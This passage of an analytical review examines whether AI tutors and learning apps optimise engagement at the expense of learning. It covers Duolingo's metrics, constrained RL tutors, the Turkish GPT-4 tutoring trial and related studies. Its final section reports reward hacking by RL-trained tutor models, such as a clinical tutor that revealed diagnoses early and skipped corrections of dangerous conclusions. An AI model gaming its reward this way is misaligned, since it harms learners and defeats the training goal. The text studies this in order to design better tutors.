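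Older Junyi data support the same conclusion. EduData's *Junyi*, a guide to records collected up to January 2015, reports that students answered correctly on the first attempt in 82.8% of almost 26 million records, but that only 4.6% marked the moment when a student became proficient in an exercise. At least 78% of the records were therefore correct answers without new proficiency. The platform may have changed its definition of progress since then, but by the companion paper's method, most ordinary practice on the site would have counted as engagement without learning.

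Some of this practice may still have been wasted. In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues cite an estimate that practice beyond mastery can make up as much as 58% of all practice in a system that hasn't been optimised. But their own results suggest that such practice isn't necessarily harmful. They studied 543 students using Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp in seven African countries. Students who finished one short lesson with an estimated mastery of at least 0.98 answered 83% of the next lesson's questions correctly, against 69% for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. After adjustment for differences between students and problems, the advantage was about 4 percentage points. Students weren't randomly assigned to these levels, so some of the remaining advantage may be because stronger students reached the higher level. Even so, students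 might learn less if a system stopped everyone at 0.95.

Finding harm would require a comparison with another way of teaching, which the Junyi and XES3G5M figures don't include. Khan Academy made such a comparison when it tested a new model for judging proficiency. Students needed fewer problems to become proficient and were about as likely as under the old model to get the next problem right, so the old model's extra problems had probably added little. An unassisted test a month later would be even better evidence.

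Reward hacking also requires a system that optimises the reward, and Olukola and Rahimi don't show that a tutor trained to maximise engagement chose the exercises on either platform. In the older Junyi data, only some of the exercises were suggestions based on prerequisites. Even if such a tutor did exist, a count of correct answers without upgrades would be a poor warning sign, because a platform could reduce it to zero by granting an upgrade after every correct answer, including those that followed a generous hint.

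### Limiting which concepts a tutor can teach

The companion paper proposes mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimisation (MC-CPO) as a remedy. The tutor is still rewarded for engagement, but two mechanisms restrict how it can earn that reward.

The first is the prerequisite rule, which is now part of training. Each action presents a concept to the student, and the software gives a concept zero probability until the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite passes a threshold, which is 0.7 in the larger experiments.

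The second mechanism puts limits on three costs, which correspond roughly to the progress, demand and alignment rules. During training, the software adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$J(\pi) - \sum_{i=2}^{4} \lambda_i \left(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i\right),$$

where $J$ is engagement, $J_{c_i}$ is the cost of breaking rule $i$ and $d_i$ is the limit on that cost. If a cost is above its limit, the software increases the penalty $\lambda_i$, and if it is below, the software reduces the penalty, though never below zero. The designer chooses how much rule-breaking to allow, and the software works out how heavily to penalise it. The mixed tutor had no such adjustment, and its weights stayed the same however much it encouraged students.

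Olukola and Rahimi illustrate the method with a tutor that has two actions. One earns 1 unit of engagement and teaches nothing, and the other earns 0.6 and teaches. An unconstrained tutor learns to choose the useless action about 99.9% of the time. If a filter blocks that action after training, the tutor earns almost nothing, because it never learned to use the other one. A tutor trained with MC-CPO learns to teach and earns 0.6. Olukola and Rahimi prove that there are cases where every filter of a certain type does worse than training under the constraints. The result depends heavily on the type of filter, because one that replaced the blocked action with the teaching action would do just as well, and the condition they state for the theorem seems to allow such a filter.

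MC-CPO was less successful in a slightly harder test with five concepts in a chain. The unconstrained tutor chose the useless action 93% of the time and MC-CPO chose it 30% of the time, with large differences between training runs.

Olukola and Rahimi also tested MC-CPO in environments based on the two platforms, with 14 concepts each. The table compares it with a tutor that maximised engagement without limits on the three costs.

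| | Junyi, no limits | Junyi, MC-CPO | XES3G5M, no limits | XES3G5M, MC-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement reward | 30.21 | 29.27 | 34.64 | 32.26 |
| Mastery gain per episode | 0.729 | 0.862 | 0.796 | 1.226 |
| Training runs within all three limits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Mastery gains rose by 18% on Junyi and 54% on XES3G5M, while engagement fell by 3% and 7%. These are substantial improvements for a small loss of engagement, but the students were simulated. The real data supplied the prerequisites and past estimates of mastery, and no one on either platform used the new tutor. On XES3G5M, the tutor without limits had the same results, to every reported digit, as in an earlier, purely simulated experiment with 15 concepts, which suggests that the real data had little effect on the test.

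The last row is worse than it looks, because a run could pass by cutting each cost by just 1%. Olukola and Rahimi set each limit at 90% of the unconstrained tutor's cost and then allowed a tolerance of 10%. On Junyi, no run cut all three costs by even 1%, and the cost for insufficient progress rose from 0.674 to 0.707.

Olukola and Rahimi argue that the tutor needed hard limits rather than a better reward, because a tutor with penalties subtracted from its reward did no better than one without penalties. The two tutors' results were identical in every reported figure, which is suspicious. Applying the penalty formula to the XES3G5M results gives a penalised reward of about 7.0 for the unconstrained tutor and 9.3 for MC-CPO, so a tutor that successfully maximised this reward should have moved towards MC-CPO's behaviour. It seems more likely that the penalties never affected training than that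 penalties can't work.

The companion paper also doesn't test a tutor rewarded only for mastery. In SmartTutor, that simpler change did about as well as the constraints. Constraints are useful when a company insists on keeping engagement in the reward, or when no one can measure learning well enough to reward it directly. But MC-CPO's constraints also use estimates of mastery, so they still depend on a good student model.

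A poor model of mastery could also make MC-CPO unfair. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that slower learners will have fewer concepts open to them for longer, and they recommend checking how quickly different kinds of student progress. They added random errors to the mastery estimates and found that the tutor's engagement reward fell by less than 0.4%, but errors in real tutors aren't always random. On some skills in MATHia, the model predicted success much less often for poor readers, even when they had given the same answer as other students. If MC-CPO used such a model, it could keep withholding concepts that those students were ready to learn. Comparing groups would help to find this problem, and correcting the estimates would reduce it, but the tutor would still be maximising engagement.

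## Duolingo and the case for optimising engagement

Duolingo's language-learning app, which also teaches chess, maths and music, had about 65 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026. The company is unusually open about how it judges changes to the app, and most of the measures it publishes track how much people use it. That doesn't show that users learn less than they could. People can delete the app whenever they like, so Duolingo may need to keep them coming back to teach them anything.

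### What the company measures

Duolingo makes most decisions by A/B test, giving a change to a random share of users and comparing them with everyone else. It runs hundreds of these tests a week, according to *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026), and its latest monthly total of tests was about 90% higher than a year earlier.

Duolingo's early tests measured sign-ups and daily active users. First Round Review's *The Tenets of A/B Testing from Duolingo's Master Growth Hacker* describes one that let newcomers try the app before creating an account, which raised daily active users by about 20%. A daily active user is anyone who engages with the app, or with the learning section of the website, on a given day, whether or not they finish a lesson.

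Duolingo's main measure of how well the app holds people is now the current user retention rate. Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q2 2026* (2026) defines this as the share of people active both today and in the past seven days who return tomorrow. The rate was 84%, up by about 1% in a year. Small changes matter because they compound. If every user had the same chance of returning each day, a rate of 83% would mean an average of 4.88 further days before the first missed one, and a rate of 84% would mean 5.25, almost 8% more. Lenny's Newsletter describes a retention team responsible for this number, inside a larger growth group responsible for daily users.

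Duolingo's priorities have shifted since 2025, mostly between revenue and use. In *Shareholder letter Q3 2025* (2025), chief executive Luis von Ahn announced that user growth would take priority over revenue in deciding which tested changes to launch, and that the company would invest more in teaching. *Shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* reported that the decision would mean giving up more than $50 million in bookings (what customers pay), because the company would not push free users towards subscriptions with, for example, more adverts. It also set a goal of 100 million daily users in 2028. By August 2026 the stated targets for testing were retention, learning outcomes and revenue, and the first two ranked above revenue. In November von Ahn said that the tests had mainly improved retention, and management was starting to emphasise revenue again.

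Staff also have a direct financial interest in how many people use the app each day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Duolingo set aside $11.4 million for a company-wide bonus that depends on the number of daily users in the fourth quarter.

Learning outcomes are harder to find in these documents. The August letter gives the retention rate but no figure for learning. When Duolingo tested leaderboards, learners started and completed more lessons, and the company counted this as a win for "both engagement and learning". But learners can climb a leaderboard by repeating lessons they find easy.

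Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, describe a method Duolingo developed for estimating how soon a learner will forget a word. It predicted recall much better than older methods did. When they tested this model of memory on real users, they reported a 12% rise in daily engagement but did not compare how much users with and without it later remembered.

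### How the app chooses a reminder

*A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes how Duolingo picks the wording of its daily practice reminder. The algorithm is a bandit, like the simulated tutor that over-used encouragement, but it chooses among pre-written messages. It receives a reward when the learner completes a lesson within two hours of the reminder.

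Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* explains why an ordinary bandit algorithm wouldn't work. Some messages, such as those about a streak (the number of days in a row someone has practised), suit only some people. People with long streaks tend to practise whatever message they get, so a raw success rate would make streak messages look far more effective than they are. Messages also become less effective when repeated, but an ordinary bandit finds the best option and keeps using it. Both problems showed up in the records of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days.

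The algorithm therefore works as follows.

1. It removes the messages for which the learner isn't eligible.
2. It scores each remaining message by comparing how often learners practised after receiving it with how often eligible learners practised after receiving a different one.
3. It subtracts a penalty if this learner has seen the message recently.
4. It chooses at random, strongly favouring high scores, so that it keeps collecting some data on the weaker messages.

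The score after the penalty is

$$s = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\mu^-} - \gamma \cdot 0.5^{d/h},$$

where $\mu^+$ is the success rate with the message, $\mu^-$ is the rate for eligible learners who got another one, and $d$ is the number of days since this learner last saw it. The penalty starts at $\gamma$ and halves every $h$ days. Duolingo took the shape of this curve from its model of how people forget words.

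Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10.6% of learners practise after message A and 10% of comparable learners practise after something else. A's score is the relative increase, 0.06. Message B is for people with streaks, and its rates are 40.4% and 40%, so it scores only 0.01. Suppose also that the penalty for having seen a message recently starts at 0.08 and halves every ten days. Five days after a learner sees A, its score is about 0.003, so a learner who is eligible for both messages and hasn't seen B recently will probably get B. After ten days, A's score is back up to 0.02, and A is again the more likely choice.

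In a live test, the algorithm raised daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%, compared with what Yancey and Settles call a strong baseline. At the app's 2026 size, a 0.5% increase would be more than 300,000 people a day.

This bandit can do much less harm than a tutor that optimises engagement during a lesson. It can't make the exercises easier or replace them with praise, and it gets no reward when a learner merely opens the app. Whether the extra lessons teach anything depends on the rest of the app.

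### A learner who quits learns nothing

The argument for optimising engagement is that learning a language takes regular practice over months or years, and most Duolingo users have no teacher or exam to make them continue. Mind the Product's *Lessons from Duolingo's product handbook* quotes the company citing this need for practice as a reason for its focus on retention. *Lessons From The Green Owl*, an essay about four years of working at Duolingo, argues more forcefully that a feature that helps 5 people and drives away 95 causes a net loss of learning. It also defends animations as a way to keep people using the app long enough to form a habit, in competition with TikTok and mobile games.

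This is a good argument, but simulations of tutoring often can't capture it. If every simulated student stays for a fixed number of turns, engagement can't increase the amount of teaching they get. Duolingo's retention measure also helps its case. It counts whether learners return the next day, regardless of how long each session lasts, so it favours spaced practice over cramming.

How much teaching quality could a company give up for more use? Total learning is the time people spend multiplied by what they learn per hour. If a change raises time by a fraction $u$ and lowers learning per hour by a fraction $f$, total learning rises only when

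$$(1+u)(1-f) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad f < \frac{u}{1+u}.$$

A change that adds 10% more practice is worth making as long as each hour teaches no more than about 9% less.

Total learning can rise even when some students learn less, though. Suppose 1,000 beginners try a demanding version of an app, and 100 of them stay for 50 hours each, learning one unit per hour. An easier version keeps those 100 and another 100 for the same 50 hours, but teaches only 0.7 units per hour. Total learning rises from 5,000 units to 7,000, but the committed learners, who would have stayed with either version, each learn 35 units instead of 50. Comparing results by sex or income would not reveal this loss if both kinds of learner were equally common in every group. Offering the committed learners harder lessons would avoid most of it.

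So the defence holds when the extra engagement comes from activities that teach and any loss of teaching per hour is small enough. Some of Duolingo's growth is hard to classify by that standard. In June 2026 it let people restore their longest-ever streak by completing three lessons, and 15.4 million did, including nearly 8 million who had no active streak. Anyone who then resumed studying supports the defence, but anyone who just repeated three easy lessons and left again does not. Both counted as daily users on the days they came.

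Duolingo also argues the reverse, that better teaching will bring people back and lead them to recommend the app. If that is right, retention over several years would be a reasonable proxy for learning. But in his 2025 letter, von Ahn ranks teaching as the slowest of the three investments to affect user growth. A better lesson could easily fail a test lasting a few weeks because its benefit had not yet appeared. Harder practice is at particular risk, since many learners misjudge which methods work for them.

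Duolingo sometimes gives up short-term gains in use. More notifications would raise daily use at first, but the company's handbook says it limits them because people who feel bombarded switch them off or leave. This protects long-term retention, which is a better target than the next day's user count but still doesn't measure how much users have learned.

### What learners know afterwards

Several studies have tested Duolingo's users. Vesselinov and Grego (2012) carried out the *Duolingo Effectiveness Study* for the company. Jiang, Rollinson and colleagues (2021), most of them Duolingo employees, wrote *Evaluating the Reading and Listening Outcomes of Beginning-Level Duolingo Courses*. Independent researchers have run smaller studies, including *Mobile-Assisted Language Learning* (Loewen, Crowther and colleagues, 2019) and *The Effects of a Mobile Gamification App on Elementary Students'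 Spanish Achievement and Self-Efficacy* (Rachels and Rockinson-Szapkiw, 2018).

| Study | Learners | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesselinov and Grego | 88 Spanish learners who finished the study | Placement test before and after eight weeks; no control group | About 34 hours of use matched a first university semester |
| Jiang and colleagues | 225 American adults who had completed the beginner material in Spanish or French | One test at the end, set against university students' scores | Reading and listening similar to students after four semesters |
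| Loewen and colleagues | 9 people learning Turkish | Followed for one semester; no control group | Scores improved, and more time on the app went with larger gains |
| Rachels and Rockinson-Szapkiw | More than 150 American third- and fourth-graders | Spanish through the app or from a teacher, without random assignment | No significant difference |

These results make it hard to claim that the app teaches nothing, but they are much weaker evidence about the typical user. The 34-hour estimate leaves out people who dropped out of the study, and Jiang and colleagues chose people who had finished the beginner material, which only a persistent minority do. People who persist probably also differ in motivation and ability, so others might not have done as well even with the same hours. However, heavy dropout is what we would expect if Duolingo's defence were right. If most people stop before they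 have learned much, retention is a large part of the problem.

The measures are narrow too. Jiang and colleagues tested reading and listening, while Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q1 / FY 2026* (2026) calls speaking practice "historically the biggest gap" for its learners. The app has also changed a lot since these studies. Above all, the studies evaluate the app as a whole, and an app can teach well even if some of its features raise use without adding to learning, or teach less than the ones they replaced.

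### An experiment the defence could fail

A direct experiment would randomly assign new users to receive a change or not, then give both groups an unaided language test some months later. If the change increased use but not the delayed test scores, the defence would fail for that change. The published results on reminders, leaderboards and the memory model can't show whether the defence holds, because they report gains in use and include no delayed test.

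The test would have to include people who had quit. Suppose that without the change, 20 out of 100 users remain and score 60 on average. With the change, the same 20 remain with the same scores, and 10 weaker learners who score 40 also stay. The average among remaining users falls to 53, although nobody has learned less and those 10 may have learned more. Duolingo would need to invite everyone it had originally assigned to either group, and perhaps pay those who had quit to take the test.

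Duolingo already has some of the tools to measure learning. *Methods for Language Learning Assessment at Scale* (Portnoff, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways Duolingo inserts test questions into the app, separately from ordinary practice. Duolingo could use these questions to compare how much active users learn from different versions of the app, but people who have left won't see them.

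Sample size is the other difficulty. Suppose a course normally raises scores by half a standard deviation and learning grows in proportion to practice. A change that added 0.5% more practice would raise scores by 0.0025 standard deviations, and detecting that reliably would take about 2.5 million test-takers in each group. Duolingo can't realistically test every reminder this way, but it could withhold a year's worth of retention features from one group. If those features together added 20% more practice, about 1,600 test-takers per group would be enough.

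The results could then limit what the company launches. According to Sanders, Duolingo already requires that new ways of making money not make the app worse for free users. A similar rule for retention would block any package of features that lowered delayed test scores, however many people it brought back.

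## A GPT-4 tutor that raised practice scores and lowered exam scores

Unlike Duolingo's published tests of new features, an experiment at a high school in Turkey included an unaided exam. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which some students practised maths with OpenAI's GPT-4 and everyone then took the exam without it. Students who used one version of the tutor did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam than students who had no AI.

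The experiment ran in autumn 2023 and involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes, from ninth to eleventh grade. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic and worked through examples. Students then practised on a set of problems and finally took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem used the same idea as a problem in the practice set. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

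Only the practice period differed between classes. Control classes used their textbooks and notes. Classes in the "GPT Base" arm also got laptops with a chat window much like ChatGPT's. Classes in the "GPT Tutor" arm got the same window, but the model behind it had much longer instructions. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to the three arms, using a program that accounted for the timetable and the limited number of laptops. Apart from the honours classes, which the main analysis leaves out, the school had already placed students in classes at random, so chance decided which students got which tutor. The main sample has 320 students in the control arm, 242 with GPT Base and 277 with GPT Tutor.

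### What the two tutors were told

Bastani and colleagues' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the prompts for one eleventh-grade problem, in which students find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.

The GPT Base prompt is only a few sentences long. It contains the problem, the goal of tutoring the student through it, and a direction to follow the student's instructions carefully. If a student types "What is the answer?", that counts as an instruction to follow.

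The GPT Tutor prompt tells the model never to give the full solution. The model has to ask what the student has done so far, then give as little information as will get the student moving again. It may confirm a correct answer, but should ask the student to explain it. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor also receives the correct solution in four steps and teachers' notes on likely mistakes, such as taking the slope of the line to be 2 instead of 2/3.

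### Practice scores and exam scores

The table shows average scores out of 100. For the two tutors, they are the control average plus the estimated effect.

| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any AI available | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base lowered exam scores by 5.4 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. A comparison that the researchers had registered in advance, which did not adjust for earlier grades or for the teacher, found a drop of 3.5 points. Both drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

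The 0.4-point loss with GPT Tutor could easily be due to chance. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so GPT Tutor may have slightly harmed or slightly helped students. It had more than doubled practice scores, but almost none of that gain remained an hour later.

A school that went by practice scores would have ranked GPT Tutor first, GPT Base second and a textbook without AI last. The two tutors are in the right order, but GPT Base should rank below the textbook.

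Students took the exam straight after practice, so it still measured what Soderstrom and Bjork call performance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the loss lasted.

### Asking for the answer

Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", copying its answers instead of working the problems out. The chat logs fit this explanation. In each of the four sessions, students most often opened a conversation with GPT Base by pasting in the question or asking for the answer, which together made up 49% to 68% of opening messages. Students with GPT Tutor also pasted in questions at first, but by the fourth session they most often opened with their own attempted answer (24%). They also spent about two minutes (13%) longer per session in conversation with the tutor.

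The logs can't prove that copying caused the loss. Students had less reason to keep asking GPT Tutor for answers because it refused to give them, so the change in their messages doesn't show how much more they were thinking. Suddenly losing a tool they relied on seems a weak alternative explanation for students' poor exam results, because those with GPT Tutor also lost their laptops and their scores held up.

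The grading rule probably encouraged copying, because practice counted towards the final grade and a student who copied a correct answer earned marks for it. Students therefore had a reason to maximise practice scores, whatever the tutor was built to do. Ungraded practice might have reduced the harm without any change to GPT Base, but the experiment didn't include it.

Students didn't notice the problem. In a short survey after each exam, those who had used GPT Base rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as the control students did. Those who had used GPT Tutor believed they had done better than they would have otherwise, though their scores were no higher than the control group's. In exchange for AI help, students who had used GPT Base were willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time than control students, and those who had used GPT Tutor nearly four more. Rewarding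 a tutor for student satisfaction would not have corrected this. Student ratings at the Air Force Academy were also a poor guide to results in later courses.

### Wrong answers or a wrong aim

GPT Base was also often wrong. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51% of the time. The method was wrong in 42% of its responses, and only the arithmetic was wrong in 8%. Perhaps students did badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods.

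Bastani and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that GPT Base's wrong methods misled students. If they had, exam scores should have fallen most on problems whose practice counterparts GPT Base usually got wrong, but there was no clear sign of this. Also, GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did. High-school students could have caught the arithmetic errors if they had been following the working, which suggests that they were copying the answers.

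The paper's own estimates suggest that the errors may have mattered more than this implies. The regression behind the first argument predicts an exam loss of 3.5 points on problems that GPT Base always gets right, and about 5.5 points at its actual error rates. If these estimates are right, wrong answers account for a little over a third of the harm. But none of them is precise, and the 3.5 points is not statistically different from zero.

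In the same regression, GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems it always got right, as much as GPT Tutor did on average. So most of GPT Tutor's advantage over GPT Base in practice probably came from having the right answers. Giving GPT Base the solutions would have made it look far better during practice, but might still have left students worse off in the exam.

This may be a case of objective misspecification. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of their responses. A person who wants to finish a problem will tend to prefer a complete answer to a hint. If the goal is teaching, such ratings are a proxy for it, and a poor one when the student would rather not do the work.

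The experiment didn't vary how the model was trained. Both tutors ran on GPT-4, and both were prompted to help a student learn or solve a problem. They differed in how far the model had to go along with the student's requests and in how much information it had about the problem. Separating the effects of these differences would have taken two more arms, one in which GPT Base had the solutions and one in which GPT Tutor had its rules but no solutions.

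A later set of experiments comes close to the first missing arm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems and an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant had the solution to every problem and would give it to anyone who asked, but unaided scores still fell. This kind of harm therefore doesn't require wrong answers, which makes the wrong aim a more likely explanation of the Turkish result. However, the participants were adults doing fractions online for a few dollars, not high-school students working for a grade.

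Complete solutions don't always do harm. Pardos and Bhandari gave 274 online workers a three-question test, five practice problems in algebra or statistics, and then the same test again. Some could open worked solutions written by ChatGPT, from which the researchers had removed the 32% that failed a quality check. These people improved significantly more than those without the solutions. But the comparison group could also ask for the bare answer and paste it in, which seems to be what did the damage in Turkey. The study therefore shows only that a correct explanation is better than an answer with no explanation.

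### What a comparison between groups would have shown

Bastani and colleagues had planned to check whether the effects depended on students' previous grades, private tutoring and hours of study. The next table shows, by previous grades, how many points higher or lower students scored than similar students who had no AI.

| | Lower-achieving half | Higher-achieving half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, practice | +17.8 | +10.1 |
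| GPT Base, exam | −4.2 | −6.8 |
| GPT Tutor, practice | +38.0 | +34.3 |
| GPT Tutor, exam | −1.4 | +0.5 |

The difference between the two halves is statistically significant only in the first row. GPT Base would have scored very well on a parity measure based on practice scores, because it narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students by nearly 8 points. An index of how unequal marks were within each class also fell during practice, with both tutors.

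In the exam, neither tutor changed that index significantly. The estimated gap between weaker and stronger students narrowed by 2.6 points with GPT Base, which may well be chance. If the narrowing is real, it is levelling down, since both halves lost and the stronger half lost more. An auditor who looked only at gaps would have found an improvement or no change, and would have missed the harm, which appears only in the comparison with students who had no AI.

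Students with private tutors gained about 7 points more from GPT Base in practice than students without them, but had no significant advantage in the exam. Hours of study made no clear difference to the effect of GPT Base on either score. The planned comparisons did not include sex.

### Later trials

Three further sets of trials have tested people without AI after they had worked with it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assistant lowered scores by 17 percentage points, which is a quarter of the control group's score and so a larger effect than the 17% that Bastani and colleagues found. The biggest gap was in debugging, perhaps because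 developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Developers with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, according to InfoQ (2026), and that difference could be chance.

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 participants. The AI group could use the assistant for most of the problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57% of those three problems and the control group solved 74%. That gap is probably too large, because they had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying. The check removed 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test taken before the practice period, and the gap shrank to 6 points.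 In the third, on reading comprehension, the gap was larger.

The third trial had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT. All the students took a test without AI straight afterwards, and nearly all took another about a week later.

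| Unaided test | After working with AI | After working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, programming quiz | 50% | 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions (second experiment) | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 76% | 89% |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | 64% | 56% |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | 54% | 50% |

The gains at Middlebury are less certain than they appear in the table. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect roughly in half, from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but the advantage there falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Even so, ordinary ChatGPT clearly didn't lower scores the way GPT Base did.

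The most likely reason is what students asked the AI to do. At Middlebury, 56% of the students with access used ChatGPT to explain concepts and 29% used it to draft text. Those who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than the control group's. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group, although all had done about equally well beforehand. Among Shen and Tamkin's developers, four who only pasted in the assistant's code averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write their code but then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%.

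People chose how to use the AI in all these studies, so more motivated people may simply have asked better questions. The groups of developers are also tiny. But the pattern recurs across very different tasks, and it suggests that a helpful assistant falls short as a tutor because it serves the student's immediate request. That comes close to the intended goal when the student wants to understand something, but not when the student wants to be finished.

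Making help less convenient might protect some learning. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and that those who asked did worse once it was taken away. Outside experiments, help is usually easy to get. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studied millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and linked generative AI to less time spent studying maths problems and less knowledge gained from them. Students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so this is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment, but it covers years of ordinary use instead of an hour.

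### Tutors designed to teach

GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm but didn't improve exam scores. An AI tutor can do better than that. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Alp Sungu, one of GPT Tutor's designers, as saying that the team tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering".

Other trials have had better results. Among those that Contractor and Reyes discuss, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students in a college physics course learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from an active-learning class. De Simone and colleagues (2025) found that after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, guided by teachers, raised test scores in Nigeria. Copilot is a general-purpose assistant, so the teachers directed the sessions towards learning.

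*AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a purpose-built learning system with a plain assistant. Learners who used the system gained 0.56 standard deviations more on an immediate test, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 1.05. The advantage appeared both for learners with little prior knowledge and for those with more, but with only 15 to 22 people per cell, these comparisons could have missed a sizeable difference. The system's lead over a language model acting as a teacher was smaller, at 0.34 standard deviations, and could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling a model to teach, which takes almost no effort.

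Like the Turkish trial, these trials don't isolate the effect of the tutor's objective, because a purpose-built tutor usually comes with chosen exercises, checked solutions and a planned order of topics as well as a different aim. The trials do show that a language model can help students during practice without reducing their later ability.

### Tests taken with AI and tests taken without it

Reviews that pool many studies can hide the difference between the two kinds of test. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) combined ten studies of programming courses, with a total of 1,069 students. Students who had learned with AI scored an average of 0.14 standard deviations higher in exams, which is not significantly different from zero. The results are much clearer when the studies are split by exam rules.

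| Exam rule | Effect of learning with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI not allowed (7 studies) | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| AI allowed (3 studies) | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

The overall average does not represent the results of either kind of exam. Scores from exams that allowed AI measure how well students work with it, which is useful to know about a future programmer, but they reveal little about what students can do alone. Whether students could use AI in the exam explained about 45% of the variation between studies. None of the other features Maier and colleagues examined, such as course length or the students' level of education, explained any. The size of the difference is uncertain, because three studies are very few and six of the ten did not use a full experimental design.

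AI may still affect unaided learning in some courses, even though the average effect is −0.06. That average could combine courses where students asked for explanations with courses where they asked for finished code, and the interval is wide enough to include effects as large as the one in Turkey.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger average benefit of 0.50 standard deviations from 36 studies of university students. The outcomes include exam results, experts' ratings of students' work and students' ratings of their own motivation and confidence. The researchers checked seven features of the studies that might explain differences in the results, but not whether students had AI during the assessment. This average can't show how much students would know without the tool. The self-ratings are a particular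 concern because the Turkish students misjudged their own learning.

Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that Springer Nature has retracted an even more favourable review because of concerns about the reliability of its findings. The review, a widely cited 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies, had reported large benefits from ChatGPT.

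## Language-model tutors trained on rewards and scored by other models

GPT Tutor, which left exam scores in the Turkish experiment almost unchanged, was ordinary GPT-4 with longer instructions. Developers can also retrain a model so that teaching becomes its normal behaviour. That takes thousands of practice lessons, so a second language model usually plays the student. Training repeats four steps:

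1. The student model gets a problem that it often can't solve alone.
2. The tutor model and the student model discuss the problem for several turns.
3. A program gives the conversation, or each of the tutor's replies, a reward.
4. RL adjusts the tutor so that behaviour with an above-average reward becomes more likely.

The developer sets the objective at step 3. They might reward the tutor when the student reaches the right answer, or when the tutor is pleasant to talk to. Researchers have tried both rewards, and both caused problems.

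### A tutor that gave away the diagnosis

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for hospital ward rounds, where a senior doctor questions a group of trainees about a patient. Language models played the trainees and the patient. The researchers trained a small open model from the Qwen family to imitate about 48,000 generated teaching dialogues, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

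In early experiments, the reward depended on whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal it early. The trainees got the right answer without weighing the evidence. Other early rewards favoured a friendly tone, and the tutor then sometimes softened or skipped a correction even when a trainee had drawn a dangerous conclusion. He et al. don't report how often either happened.

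Both are reward hacking, and neither requires bias. A tutor that tells everyone the diagnosis deprives beginners and advanced trainees of the same practice, but both groups would do well if compared on how often they reached the right diagnosis.

In the final version, a model judge scores each reply under three headings. Structure includes whether the tutor asks an open question instead of stating the answer. Analysis covers how well the tutor has understood each trainee and the group. The third heading is clinical accuracy and safety. A veto then overrides the total if the reply contains a factual error, unsafe guidance or a badly formed output:

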